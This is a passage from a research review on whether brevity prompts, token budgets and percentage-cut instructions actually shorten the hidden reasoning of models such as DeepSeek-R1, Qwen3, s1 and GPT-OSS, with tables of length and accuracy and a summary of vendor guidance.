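Accuracy fell for both models on all six tests. The 1.5B model's largest loss was 5.4 points on GSM8K, where the prompt also shortened its output by the largest percentage. Several of the other losses are small enough to be due to chance, but a drop in all twelve comparisons suggests that the prompt does reduce accuracy.

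### TALE on the same models

*DRP* (Jiang, Li and Ferraro, 2025) compares TALE, in which the model estimates its own token budget, with the paper's training method on the same two distilled models. It counts reasoning tokens and averages accuracy over five runs.

| Test | 1.5B length | 1.5B accuracy | 7B length | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −19% | 70.7% to 70.1% | −43% | 91.7% to 91.0% |
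| MATH-500 | −5% | 80.4% to 76.2% | +2% | 92.4% to 91.6% |
| AMC23 | −4% | 23 to 22 of 40 | −17% | 31 to 31 of 40 |
| AIME24 | −15% | 6 to 6 of 30 | −1% | 15 to 10 of 30 |

TALE worked well on GSM8K, where the 7B model used 522 tokens instead of 917 and lost less than a point of accuracy. On AIME24, the same model solved a third fewer problems, but its average trace was hardly any shorter, so shorter reasoning cannot easily explain the loss. The budget instruction may have disrupted the reasoning in some other way, and with only 30 problems, chance could account for part of the drop.

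Jiang and colleagues cut off AIME24 traces at 12,000 tokens to stop endless loops from inflating the averages, so their figures may not show changes in the longest traces. Hong and colleagues measured an average above that cut-off, 13,411 tokens, for the 7B model on the same test. The two papers also report different default lengths for the 7B model on GSM8K, 917 and 1,677 tokens. With differences this large, only the change within each paper is informative.

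### Losses on the problems that need the most reasoning

An average over a whole test can hide a loss on a few hard problems. Zhao and colleagues checked for this with GPT-OSS-120B and ByteDance's Doubao on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how long the model reasoned when not asked to be brief. On problems where GPT-OSS-120B had used more than about 10,000 tokens, Chain of Draft and TALE both lowered its accuracy from the default. Chain of Draft also sharply reduced the accuracy of some commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on hard problems.

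Such problems are a small part of the collection. By default, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 1,257 tokens on the test problems and solved 93.7% of them. A user with mostly ordinary questions could therefore adopt either prompt and notice little change in overall accuracy, even if the prompt made the model much less accurate on the few questions that most needed a reasoning model.

Grouping problems by the length of their default traces can exaggerate how much brevity prompts shorten reasoning on hard problems. Some problems end up in the long group because the model happened to write an unusually long trace. A second attempt with the same prompt would tend to be shorter, and probably more accurate, since very long traces often come from attempts that went wrong. This bias should make the brevity prompts look better than they are, so it cannot explain why accuracy with those prompts fell below the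 default.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison also favours their own method. The method adds a short hint from a library of solved problems to each new question, and it includes a brevity instruction. They chose this instruction separately for GPT-OSS-120B and Doubao after trying five wordings, but used standard wording for the Chain of Draft and TALE baselines on every model. Their Chain of Draft prompt also lacked the worked examples that had helped GPT-4o and Claude.

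The brevity prompt chosen for GPT-OSS-120B was the Chain of Draft instruction, which limits each reasoning step to five words. On hard problems, the model matched or exceeded its default accuracy when it also received a hint, but its accuracy fell with the instruction alone. This suggests that a model can reason tersely and still solve a hard problem if it already has an approach. The harm may come when the model still has to find an approach and the prompt discourages it from searching.

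### How much of the effect comes from the request

Comparing a brevity prompt with an unchanged prompt leaves open whether the request itself caused the difference. Any extra text might change the length of the trace. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ConPress*, tested this by adding different kinds of text to problems from the MATH set. The table gives the resulting reduction in reasoning length for the original problem:

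| Text added to the problem | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| A placeholder for a question, left empty | 17.3% | 14.6% |
| An instruction to be concise | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| The question "1+1=?" | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| A hard second problem | 49.3% | 45.9% |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a statement produced about two thirds as much shortening as the instruction to be concise, and for Qwen3-4B-Thinking about a third as much. If other models behave similarly, part of the modest shortening in *SEER*'s table may have little to do with the meaning of the prompt.

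Adding a trivial sum to the prompt shortened reasoning about twice as much as asking for concise reasoning, and the difficulty of the added question made little difference. Deng and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning is a more likely continuation when a prompt contains several questions, without any deliberate planning by the model. With eight questions in one prompt, reasoning per question fell by 67% for the distilled model and 63% for the Qwen3 model, but accuracy also fell, especially for the distilled model.

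Deng and colleagues use these multi-question traces as training data, so they too had a reason to favour the effect over the conciseness instruction. The comparison also covers only two models, and another wording of the instruction might have worked better.

### What predicts a response

The effect of a brevity prompt depends most on the model. In two separate experiments, one using *SEER*'s conciseness prompt and the other Twist and colleagues' aspects prompt, Qwen3-8B responded strongly while the distilled Llama model was hard to steer. The two models have about the same number of parameters, so the difference probably comes from their training.

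Model size is a less reliable guide to how a model will respond. In Hong and colleagues' test, the 7B model shortened its output more than the 1.5B model on all six sets of problems. But among *SEER*'s three larger distilled Qwen models, shortening increased with size on HumanEval and not on MBPP. A prompt can also hurt a larger model while helping a smaller one, as the aspects prompt did with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

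Task difficulty mainly affects the percentage saved, and default output length is a convenient measure of difficulty. Several of these papers tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In four of their tests, the model's default outputs averaged more than 8,000 tokens, and no prompt shortened them by more than about 18%. Where the default was under 2,000 tokens, the reductions ranged from 15% to 75%. Minerva-Math does not fit this pattern well, because the model solved only 37% of its problems, yet Chain of Draft cut its output by more than half.

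The effect also depends on the prompt's wording, and the best wording differs between models. On MATH problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 34% less with Chain of Draft, 23% less with a conciseness instruction and 2% more with TALE, although these figures come from three papers with different set-ups. Zhao and colleagues compared wordings more directly when they chose the instruction to accompany their hints. GPT-OSS-120B was most accurate with the five-word limit and lost noticeably more accuracy with a token budget. For Doubao, the token budget gave the best balance between accuracy and length.

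## Whether reasoning length follows a stated number

In tests that change only the number in a stated budget, reasoning length has changed much less than the number, and it has changed most on the easiest problems.

### Budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave DeepSeek-R1 the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. They asked the model to think for around that many tokens and to finish within 100 tokens of the budget. The prompt ended, "Take the budget very seriously and keep track of it."

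The model wrote about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget. Average length rose by about 20% when the budget doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, and by only another 5% when it then grew sixteenfold to 32,000. Overall, a 32-fold larger budget made the output about 26% longer (1.20 × 1.05 = 1.26).

The prompt set the budget as a target, not just a maximum, so the model missed it by writing too little as well as too much. An 8,000-token trace has an adherence error of +7 against a budget of 1,000 tokens and −0.75 against a budget of 32,000.

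Accuracy was unrelated to the token budget. Since the reasoning length hardly changed, this result does not show whether DeepSeek-R1 could solve the problems in 1,000 tokens.

Marjanović and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other prompts, one of which used "less than" the stated number instead of a target, so the wording does not seem to be the cause. They concluded that prompting alone does not seem able to control the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That is a broad conclusion from three similar prompts, none of which included a way to save tokens, such as stopping at the first answer.

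In all these experiments, only one trace contains a mention of the budget, which was 16,000 tokens. Partway through the problem, the model referred to the limit and wrote, "maybe I should look for another approach". A budget could affect a model's reasoning without being mentioned, but the reasoning lengths show little sign of that.

### Limits in tokens and in steps

Unlike DeepSeek-R1, the model that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *s1* had some training in following budgets. They made s1-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. For the budget test, they trained a version that also saw a token limit with each question. They set each limit by rounding the length of the training trace up to the next power of two, so a question with a 1,500-token trace came with the instruction "Think for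 up to 2048 tokens". This training should make the model more likely to follow a token limit than one that has never seen such instructions.

These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Stated limit | Reasoning tokens used | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 9 |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 10 |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 12 |

The model used slightly more tokens under the smallest limit than under the largest. Muennighoff and colleagues count the limit as met at two of the five settings, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, because the average length was below the limit. But the ordinary s1-32B, with no length instruction, averaged 6,109 tokens on the same problems, so it would have met both limits too. The version trained on limits used more tokens than the ordinary model at every setting.

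Accuracy rose with the stated limit even though length did not. With a single run of 30 problems per setting, a difference of four problems could be due to chance. The limit may also have changed how the model reasoned without changing how much it wrote.

Muennighoff and colleagues then tried using steps instead of tokens, in case counting tokens was the difficulty. They defined a step as a block of text between blank lines and trained another version of the model to count down the steps as it reasoned ("64 steps left", "63 steps left" and so on). In early trials, the model had followed a countdown better than a count upwards.

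A step limit restricts length only if the steps stay about the same size. A model could write 7,500 tokens as 136 steps of about 55 tokens or as 16 steps of about 470. The second version would obey a 16-step limit and save nothing. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their model did something like this, writing longer steps when it had fewer of them. Their figures, again from AIME 2024, support this only in part. In the "stopped" columns, software ended the trace once the countdown reached zero:

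| Step limit | Steps, prompt alone | Tokens per step, prompt alone | Total tokens, prompt alone | Steps, stopped | Tokens per step, stopped | Total tokens, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 123 | 60 | 7,252 | 16 | 96 | 1,517 |
| 32 | 90 | 70 | 6,277 | 32 | 94 | 2,963 |
| 64 | 80 | 69 | 5,396 | 59 | 80 | 4,636 |
| 128 | 82 | 66 | 5,552 | 78 | 70 | 5,409 |
| 256 | 136 | 56 | 7,551 | 136 | 56 | 7,551 |

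With the prompt alone, total length stayed similar mainly because the model did not keep to the step limit. When told to use up to 16 steps, it used 123, and it sometimes continued the countdown into negative numbers. These steps were hardly longer than those under the 256-step limit.

When software stopped the trace after 16 steps, those steps were 1.7 times as long as the steps under the loosest limit. Total length still fell by 80%, so the longer steps offset only a small part of the reduction. Even this may overstate how much the model compensated, because the stopped traces contain only the first 16 steps, and early steps may be longer under any limit. Subtracting the length of the stopped run from that of the full run suggests that the steps after the sixteenth averaged about 54 tokens.

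The result also depends on whether the limit is counted in tokens or in steps. Muennighoff and colleagues allowed 100 tokens per step, so a limit of 64 steps became 6,400 tokens. With the prompt alone, the model met three of the five limits counted in tokens but only two counted in steps, because it used 80 steps when the limit was 64. In these runs it solved between 7 and 11 of the 30 problems, with no clear trend.

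### "Short" and "long" thinking

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested two instructions without numbers, this time on the ordinary s1-32B. One asked for "a short amount of thinking" and told the model not to spend too long double-checking. The other asked for "a long amount of thinking" and told it to use any spare time to check its work. Each entry gives the average number of reasoning tokens, with accuracy in brackets:

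| Test | No instruction | "Short" | "Long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6,109 (50.0%) | 8,033 (30.0%) | 9,651 (36.7%) |
| MATH-500 | 3,298 (93.0%) | 2,537 (90.4%) | 3,875 (91.4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 3,510 (57.6%) | 4,177 (56.6%) | 4,827 (51.0%) |

The "short" prompt produced 13% to 35% fewer tokens than the "long" one on all three tests, so the model responded to the difference in wording. But compared with no instruction, asking for short thinking reduced length only on MATH-500. It made reasoning 31% longer on AIME 2024 and 19% longer on GPQA Diamond. Without the no-instruction baseline, the "short" prompt would have appeared to shorten reasoning on all three tests.

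Both instructions also lowered accuracy on every test. The model may have been unusually sensitive to unfamiliar text in the prompt, since it learned to reason from only 1,000 examples.

### Percentage cuts

A prompt can also specify a percentage cut from the model's usual reasoning length. This is harder to follow than a token limit, because the model would have to estimate how long its trace would otherwise have been.

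In *DART*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that asked Qwen3-8B to cut its reasoning tokens by 10% to 90% on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500. The strongest prompt was "Please reduce 90% of the tokens in your Chain-of-Thought process". The second column below is calculated from the model's usual 4,602 tokens.

| Requested cut | Tokens if the model complied exactly | Tokens used | Actual cut | Accuracy |
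|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4,602 | – | 94.6% |
| 10% | 4,142 | 3,281 | 28.7% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 3,682 | 3,356 | 27.1% | 95.4% |
| 30% | 3,222 | 3,205 | 30.4% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 2,761 | 3,242 | 29.6% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 2,301 | 2,892 | 37.2% | 95.8% |
| 60% | 1,841 | 3,146 | 31.6% | 95.2% |
| 70% | 1,381 | 3,009 | 34.6% | 94.6% |
| 80% | 920 | 2,782 | 39.5% | 95.6% |
| 90% | 460 | 2,637 | 42.7% | 95.2% |

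Every request shortened the reasoning, by between 27% and 43%, with almost no change in accuracy. The cut was nearly three times the requested size with the 10% prompt and less than half the requested size with the 90% prompt. With the 30% prompt, the cut almost matched the request, so testing that prompt alone would have suggested that the stated number precisely controls reasoning length.

Larger requests generally produced larger cuts. But the mildest request already produced most of the shortening, and raising the request from 10% to 90% added only 14 percentage points. In the same paper, Chain of Draft, which limits each step to five words but sets no total, shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 36.6%, almost the same as the request to cut it in half.

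Zhang and colleagues ran these tests to show that prompts control length poorly compared with their own training method. They tried only one sentence in the prompt, and stating the target in tokens might have worked better.

Results with TALE, in which the model sets its own token budget, show that a prompt with a number can have a much larger effect, but not reliably. With Qwen3-14B, average reasoning on GSM8K fell from 1,399 tokens to 94. On AIME 2025 it fell from 13,324 to 951, and the model solved 5 of 30 problems, down from 19. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller model from the same family, reasoning on GSM8K rose from 1,253 tokens to 4,295.

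These lengths show that Qwen3-14B can write very short traces after a budget prompt, even though Carlon and colleagues found that a fixed limit of 512 tokens barely shortened the same model's reasoning. The lengths alone do not show whether either model kept to its own estimate.

### Small budgets on school arithmetic

Stated numbers had their clearest effect on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems. Verma asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and repeated each test with five random seeds:

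| Model | Stated budget | Tokens used | Adherence error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B went over the 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems and over the 1,024-token budget on 15.7%. The negative errors mean that the model used fewer tokens than the budget, which complies with the prompt because the budget was an upper limit.

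Verma concludes that both models move towards a length that depends on the problem, whatever the prompt asks for. The errors are positive when the budget is tight and negative when it is loose, as they would be if the model wrote a similar amount regardless of the budget.

The stated number still had some effect. Qwen3-8B's output grew 54% when the budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, and another 10% when it rose to 1,024. The larger model's output also grew at each step.

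Verma gives no figures for the models without a budget, but Qwen3-8B averaged 1,888 reasoning tokens on GSM8K by default in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the default in Verma's tests was near that, even the 1,024-token budget cut the model's reasoning by more than half. The budget would then have worked much like a strong general request for brevity, and the number itself would have had a smaller effect.

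Accuracy was flat across the budgets for both models.

### How closely length followed the budget

The tests use different models, problems and prompts, so their token counts are not comparable. The relation between length and budget is easier to compare. For each test, one can take the smallest and largest budgets and calculate:

slope = log(length at largest budget / length at smallest budget) / log(largest budget / smallest budget)

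For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the ratio is log(735/433) / log(1,024/256), or 0.38. For the percentage test, the budgets are the lengths the reasoning would have had if the model had followed the instruction exactly.

| Model and test | Budget grew by a factor of | Length grew by a factor of | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 trained on token limits, AIME 2024 | 16 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 32 | 1.26 | 0.07 |
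| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500, percentage cuts | 9 | 1.24 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 4 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 4 | 1.70 | 0.38 |

In every test, reasoning length changed much less than the budget, and the model overshot the tightest budget. Similarly, Carlon and colleagues measured slopes below 0.02 for Qwen3-14B over a 32-fold range of budgets, and Twist and colleagues found that models did not reliably stay within an explicit token budget on programming tasks.

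The slope is lowest on the hardest problems and highest on the easiest. Loose budgets may explain part of this, since DeepSeek-R1's two largest budgets were well above the number of tokens it wrote. But length barely changed between budgets of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, which were both far below the 8,000 it wrote.

Task difficulty probably explains more of the pattern. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B for under 256 tokens on GSM8K, it wrote 433. When Zhang and colleagues asked the same model for a cut that would have left 460 tokens on MATH-500, it wrote 2,637, about six times as much even though the target was looser. The prompts were worded differently, but neither prompt changed the length by nearly as large a factor as the change of problems did. An easy problem takes only a few steps, so a model can skip a lot of rechecking and still finish. On a competition problem, it may still have no answer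 when it reaches the limit.

The difference could also be due to the models, because the AIME results come from DeepSeek-R1 and s1 and the GSM8K results from Qwen3. The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to test the same token budgets on the same model with both easy and hard problems, which none of these four papers did.

The flat accuracy in most of these tests is weak evidence that tight budgets preserve accuracy, because the models mostly kept reasoning at close to their usual length for the prompt.

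### How a loose budget can look like obedience

DeepSeek-R1 averages about 8,000 tokens on AIME 2024, which is within a limit of 16,000 or 32,000 even if the model ignores the limit. In a test of only those two limits, the model would therefore appear to comply.

The same problem affects budgets that developers set through a provider's controls instead of in the prompt. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a test of prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, models at the medium setting used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of their budget. When models stay this far below a limit, raising it cannot be expected to change their behaviour.

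*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gives a more extreme case. It measures how reasoning affects cognitive biases, with requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 tokens under all three, well below even the lowest ceiling. The ceiling made no difference because the system converted all three requests into the same effort level.

In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting, including a requested budget of zero. Those averages were well below the two larger ceilings, but when the ceiling was 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

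A user can check whether a stated budget is limiting the reasoning by running the same questions again with a quarter of that budget. If the traces stay about as long, the original budget was not limiting them.

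## Whether the thinking gets shorter or only the answer

When a reasoning model shortens only its visible answer, the user sees a brief reply and may assume that the model also thought less.

How much a shorter answer reduces the total output depends on how much of that output is reasoning. In the sample usage record in Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning, so halving the visible answer would reduce the output by 5%. The sample in Google's *Gemini thinking* has 297 reasoning tokens and 171 answer tokens, so the same change would reduce the output by 18%.

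*SEER* reported reductions in the reasoning trace alone. Hong and colleagues counted all generated tokens, so part of the 75% reduction they found on GSM8K may have come from a shorter visible answer.

### The same rule in the trace and in the response

Kwon and colleagues built their benchmark, ReasonIF, to compare how well models follow an instruction in the two parts of the output. It has 300 questions: 53 from GSM8K, 59 from a set of school science questions, 115 from two American mathematics competitions and 73 from GPQA Diamond. Each question comes with one of six instructions:

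| Instruction | Questions | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 52 | Reason only in a named language |
| Word limit | 53 | Use fewer than a stated number of words |
| Disclaimer | 49 | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" |
| JSON | 47 | Put the reasoning in JSON, a structured data format |
| Capitals | 43 | Write in English and only in capital letters |
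| No commas | 56 | Use no commas |

They tested six open models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. Software checked every output.

Each model received every question in two versions. One prompt told the model to format its reasoning according to the rule, and the software checked the trace. The other told it to write out its reasoning in the main response and apply the rule there, so this version tests a full written solution and not just a short final answer.

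On average, the models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their reasoning traces and 57.3% of their responses. Qwen3-235B followed it most often in its responses (78.7%), but in only 25.0% of its traces. None of the six models produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of the responses where the prompt required it. The language instruction worked best, and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time.

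One possible explanation is that the models did not know which text counted as their "reasoning". Kwon and colleagues tested this on three models with prompts that named the markers around the reasoning trace, and compliance did not change significantly.

The 15.6% average includes some traces that would have complied without the instruction. The requested language was English in 14 of the 52 language questions, so a model that always reasons in English would pass 27% of them. About a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would also meet the word limit without being told to. Together, these passes would give GPT-OSS-120B a score of about 8% on the whole benchmark even if it ignored every rule.

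### What the word limit measures

Only the 53 word-limit questions concern length. Kwon and colleagues describe the limit in the main text as the 20th percentile of each model's own trace lengths. But in an appendix they explain that the benchmark uses GPT-OSS-120B's limits for all six models, because that model typically writes the shortest traces.

A compliance rate of 20% therefore means "ignored" only for GPT-OSS-120B. A model that normally writes more would meet the same limit less often by chance. These invented trace lengths show the difference for a limit of 80 words:

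| Model | Trace lengths in words | Traces under 80 words |
|---|---|---|
| Terse model, no instruction | 70, 110, 150, 230, 400 | 1 of 5 |
| Wordy model, no instruction | 210, 330, 450, 690, 1,200 | 0 of 5 |
| Wordy model, every trace cut by two thirds | 70, 110, 150, 230, 400 | 1 of 5 |

The wordy model has shortened its reasoning by two thirds, yet it scores the same 20% as a terse model whose reasoning was unaffected by the instruction. ReasonIF can show whether a model stays within a tight limit, but a model with a low score may still have shortened its reasoning a lot.

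Comparing the trace with the response is also less fair for length than for the other rules. The limits are based on the length of traces, and a written-out solution is usually shorter than the trace that produced it, so the same word limit is easier to meet in the response. This cannot explain the results for JSON or capitals, where the rule is equally strict in both places.

### Harder questions

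Models followed the rules less often in their traces when the set of questions was harder. Kwon and colleagues measured difficulty by accuracy and, for each model, correlated accuracy with compliance across the five sources. The correlation averaged 0.78 across the six models and ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Hard questions also produce longer traces, which give the model more chances to break a rule. When Kwon and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation stayed positive for every model but fell to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for Qwen3-235B. Each correlation uses only five data points, one per source, so the adjusted figures are especially uncertain. The correlations also combine all six rules, so they do not show how difficulty affects compliance with the word limit alone.

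The problem also affects the response. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between response and trace compliance was 69.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 26.2 on AIME. If trace compliance was lower on AIME, as the correlation suggests, response compliance must have fallen by more.

### A second attempt after feedback

Kwon and colleagues also let each model try again when its trace broke the rule. They gave it the original question, its previous trace, and a notice that its reasoning had not followed the instructions. Average compliance rose by 16.6 points, and DeepSeek-R1 improved the most, by 23.7 points, but compliance stayed below 45% for every model.

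The improvement was especially large for the word limit, but there are reasons to discount it. Kwon and colleagues note that on the second attempt the models often reasoned about the conversation instead of solving the question again, which takes fewer words. The earlier trace may already have contained a solution. Chance could also account for some of the improvement, because a model that meets a limit 20% of the time would meet it at least once in two independent attempts 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). The real figure would be lower, since a model that writes a long trace for a question once will tend to do so again. The study did not include a comparison in which the models tried again without feedback.

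The second attempt doesn't save tokens, because the user pays for the first trace again as input and also pays for a new trace.

### Training on traces that follow the rules

In a final experiment, Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces after editing them to follow the rules. Simple software could put a trace in capitals or remove its commas. For the word limit, GPT-4o rewrote the trace and the researchers then truncated it.

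| | Before training | After 238 examples | After 953 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all six rules | 11% | 27% | 44% |
| Compliance, word limit | Below 38% | Lower than before | 38% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 73% | 68% |

After the first 238 training examples, compliance rose for the other kinds of rule but fell for the word limit. Compliance with the word limit recovered only with the larger set, and by then accuracy had dropped nine points. The quality of the training data may be part of the reason, since even after editing, only 72% of the word-limit examples met their own limit, compared with at least 93% for each of the other rules. The word limit is also a different kind of rule, because a model can write in capitals one word at a time but has to change how it solves the problem to finish within 80 words.

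### What users of commercial models can see

Kwon and colleagues left out commercial models such as Claude and OpenAI's o-series because, in October 2025, their developers did not provide full reasoning traces. Users still cannot read the original reasoning, but they can usually find out how long it was.

OpenAI reports only the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic returns a summary of the reasoning or no reasoning text, depending on a display setting. Google returns only the final output by default but lets developers turn on summaries. All three charge for the full reasoning.

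The length of a summary is therefore a poor guide to how long the reasoning was. Anthropic's reported count of thinking tokens covers the original reasoning, not the summary. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, subtracting reasoning tokens from output tokens gives the approximate length of the visible answer. Google reports reasoning and answer tokens separately. Developers can use these counts to see whether a brevity prompt shortened the reasoning, the answer or both, but someone using an ordinary chat window may have only the visible answer to judge by.

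### "Keep your reasoning brief"

Raindrop's *Think harder*, a 2026 post on the company's blog, describes a small test of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6. The test covered 26 combinations of model and effort setting.

The test had three short mathematics problems. One asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MISSISSIPPI", another asked how many coin flips it takes on average to get heads, tails, heads in a row, and the third was about placing eight identical balls in four boxes. The models received each problem with no added instruction, with "Keep your reasoning brief", and with a longer instruction to think hard and check carefully. Each instruction appeared either in the user message, next to the problem, or in the system message, where developers put instructions for a whole conversation.

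Raindrop reports that the instruction to be brief usually reduced token use, including at high effort settings. Placing it in the user message "used fewer total tokens in 22 of 26" combinations. That count comes from a comparison of the two placements, so the baseline is most likely the same instruction in the system message rather than no instruction. Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, for example, used 31% fewer tokens with the instruction in the user message (552) than with it in the system message (805).

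These figures are total tokens, so they do not show how much of the saving came from the reasoning. Raindrop's results for the opposite instruction, "think hard", show why this matters. Each entry gives the average without the instruction and then with it in the user message:

| Model and effort | Total tokens | Reasoning tokens | Share of the increase that was reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 424 to 704 | 42 to 54 | 4% |
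| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 212 to 320 | 60 to 114 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 283 to 422 | 144 to 210 | 47% |

On Opus 5, almost all the extra text was outside the reasoning trace. Raindrop suggests that this model tends to put some of its added reasoning into the visible output. A brevity prompt could therefore mainly shorten the answer. With no instruction, Opus 5 at low effort used only 42 reasoning tokens, 10% of its total, so any larger reduction would have to come from the visible text.

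The results for Sol are better evidence that wording can change the hidden reasoning itself. At low effort, "think hard" raised Sol's reasoning to 114 tokens, about the same as the 113 it used at high effort without the instruction. However, this instruction asked for more thinking, and a model could respond less readily to a request for less.

Raindrop calls the experiment "slightly contrived". It used only three easy problems, which cannot represent ordinary use and require little reasoning that a prompt could cut. The traces were tens or hundreds of tokens long, while many traces in the tests of open models ran to thousands.

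### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI treats "be concise" mainly as an instruction about the answer. Its *Using GPT-5.6* discusses phrases such as "Be concise" and "Keep it short" under response length and style. It warns that these phrases may be unnecessary, because the model is already more concise than its predecessor, and can make responses too brief. It suggests specifying which facts and caveats a short answer must keep.

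OpenAI also offers a verbosity setting, separate from the effort setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, low verbosity makes answers more concise while the model's reasoning approach "stays mostly the same". Prompts can further adjust the length of the answer. If "be concise" has the same effect as low verbosity, it will save few reasoning tokens, but OpenAI gives no measurements to confirm this.

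An OpenAI help article on response length makes the same division, describing verbosity as a control for detail and effort as the control for reasoning tokens. Its examples of length wording, such as "Write a 50-word summary", all describe the response. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also directs developers to the effort setting to change how much the model reasons. Its suggested prompts deal with matters such as writing style, and one tells the model not to run more software tests than a small change needs. That instruction could save tokens by reducing the model's work, but it doesn't ask the model to think briefly about the same work.

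When reasoning is off, the thinking is no longer separate from the answer. For GPT-5.4 with effort set to "none", OpenAI recommends asking the model to think or outline its steps before answering. Those steps are part of the visible output, as they were in older models, so an instruction to shorten the output could remove them.

### Anthropic's and Google's guidance

Anthropic and Google both say that a prompt can reduce thinking. Anthropic's advice is mostly about whether the model thinks at all, since current Claude models can skip thinking on simple questions. For a whole conversation, Anthropic suggests a system message explaining that thinking adds delay and is only worthwhile when it will meaningfully improve the answer. For a single request, it suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to the user message.

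Anthropic warns that the second phrase does not reliably reduce thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought when told not to deliberate at effort settings of medium and above. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort setting before trying to reduce thinking with a prompt. Because results can depend on the exact wording, it also advises developers to compare token use and answer quality with and without the instruction on their own tasks.

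Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests an instruction for Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes thinks at great length, that is more specific than "be brief" about what the model should stop doing. It tells the model to "choose an approach and commit to it" and to reconsider only if new information contradicts its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens this saves.

According to the same guide, Claude Opus 5 tends to write long answers, and lowering its effort setting reduces its thinking but does not reliably shorten those answers. Anthropic therefore recommends explicitly asking for conciseness. A developer who wants less thinking and a shorter answer from this model may need to change both the setting and the prompt.

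Google tells developers to prompt the model to think less when outputs are lengthy, but gives no example wording or measurements of the effect. For faster replies from Gemini 3, it suggests combining the low thinking level with a system instruction such as "think silently". A developer who makes both changes together cannot tell which one helped. The phrase is also ambiguous, because a model could follow it by leaving its reasoning out of the answer while thinking just as long.

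### User message or system message

Raindrop's results favour putting a brevity request in the user message. Anthropic offers wording for both the system message and the user message, and recommends the user message when only some requests need less thinking. *SEER* put its conciseness prompt in the system message, and its modest results might have been better with the same words in the user message. This is only a possibility, because Raindrop and *SEER* tested no models in common.

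In long conversations, adding a sentence to the latest user message has another advantage, which is that it leaves the prompt cache intact. This cache is the processed form of earlier text, which providers can store and charge less for when a later request reuses it. Anthropic says that changing the main effort setting partway through a conversation can make part of the cache unusable. On some models, it is also testing a way to change the effort setting for a single message without losing the cache, and it recommends this for routine requests to Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, where wording alone is unreliable.

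## What shorter reasoning does to accuracy

A model can often reason for less time without losing accuracy, but only up to a point that varies by question.

### A minimum length for each question

Lee and colleagues propose that every question has a token complexity, the smallest number of tokens with which a given model can answer it correctly. Under this hypothesis, a prompt affects accuracy only through the length of the output:

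the answer to question i is correct if length(i) ≥ τ(i), and wrong if length(i) < τ(i)

Here length(i) is the number of tokens the model writes for question i, and τ(i) is the token complexity of that question. Accuracy on a whole test is then a matter of counting:

predicted accuracy = number of questions with length(i) ≥ τ(i) / number of all questions

Suppose a test has three questions that need 50, 120 and 400 tokens. All the numbers in this example are invented.

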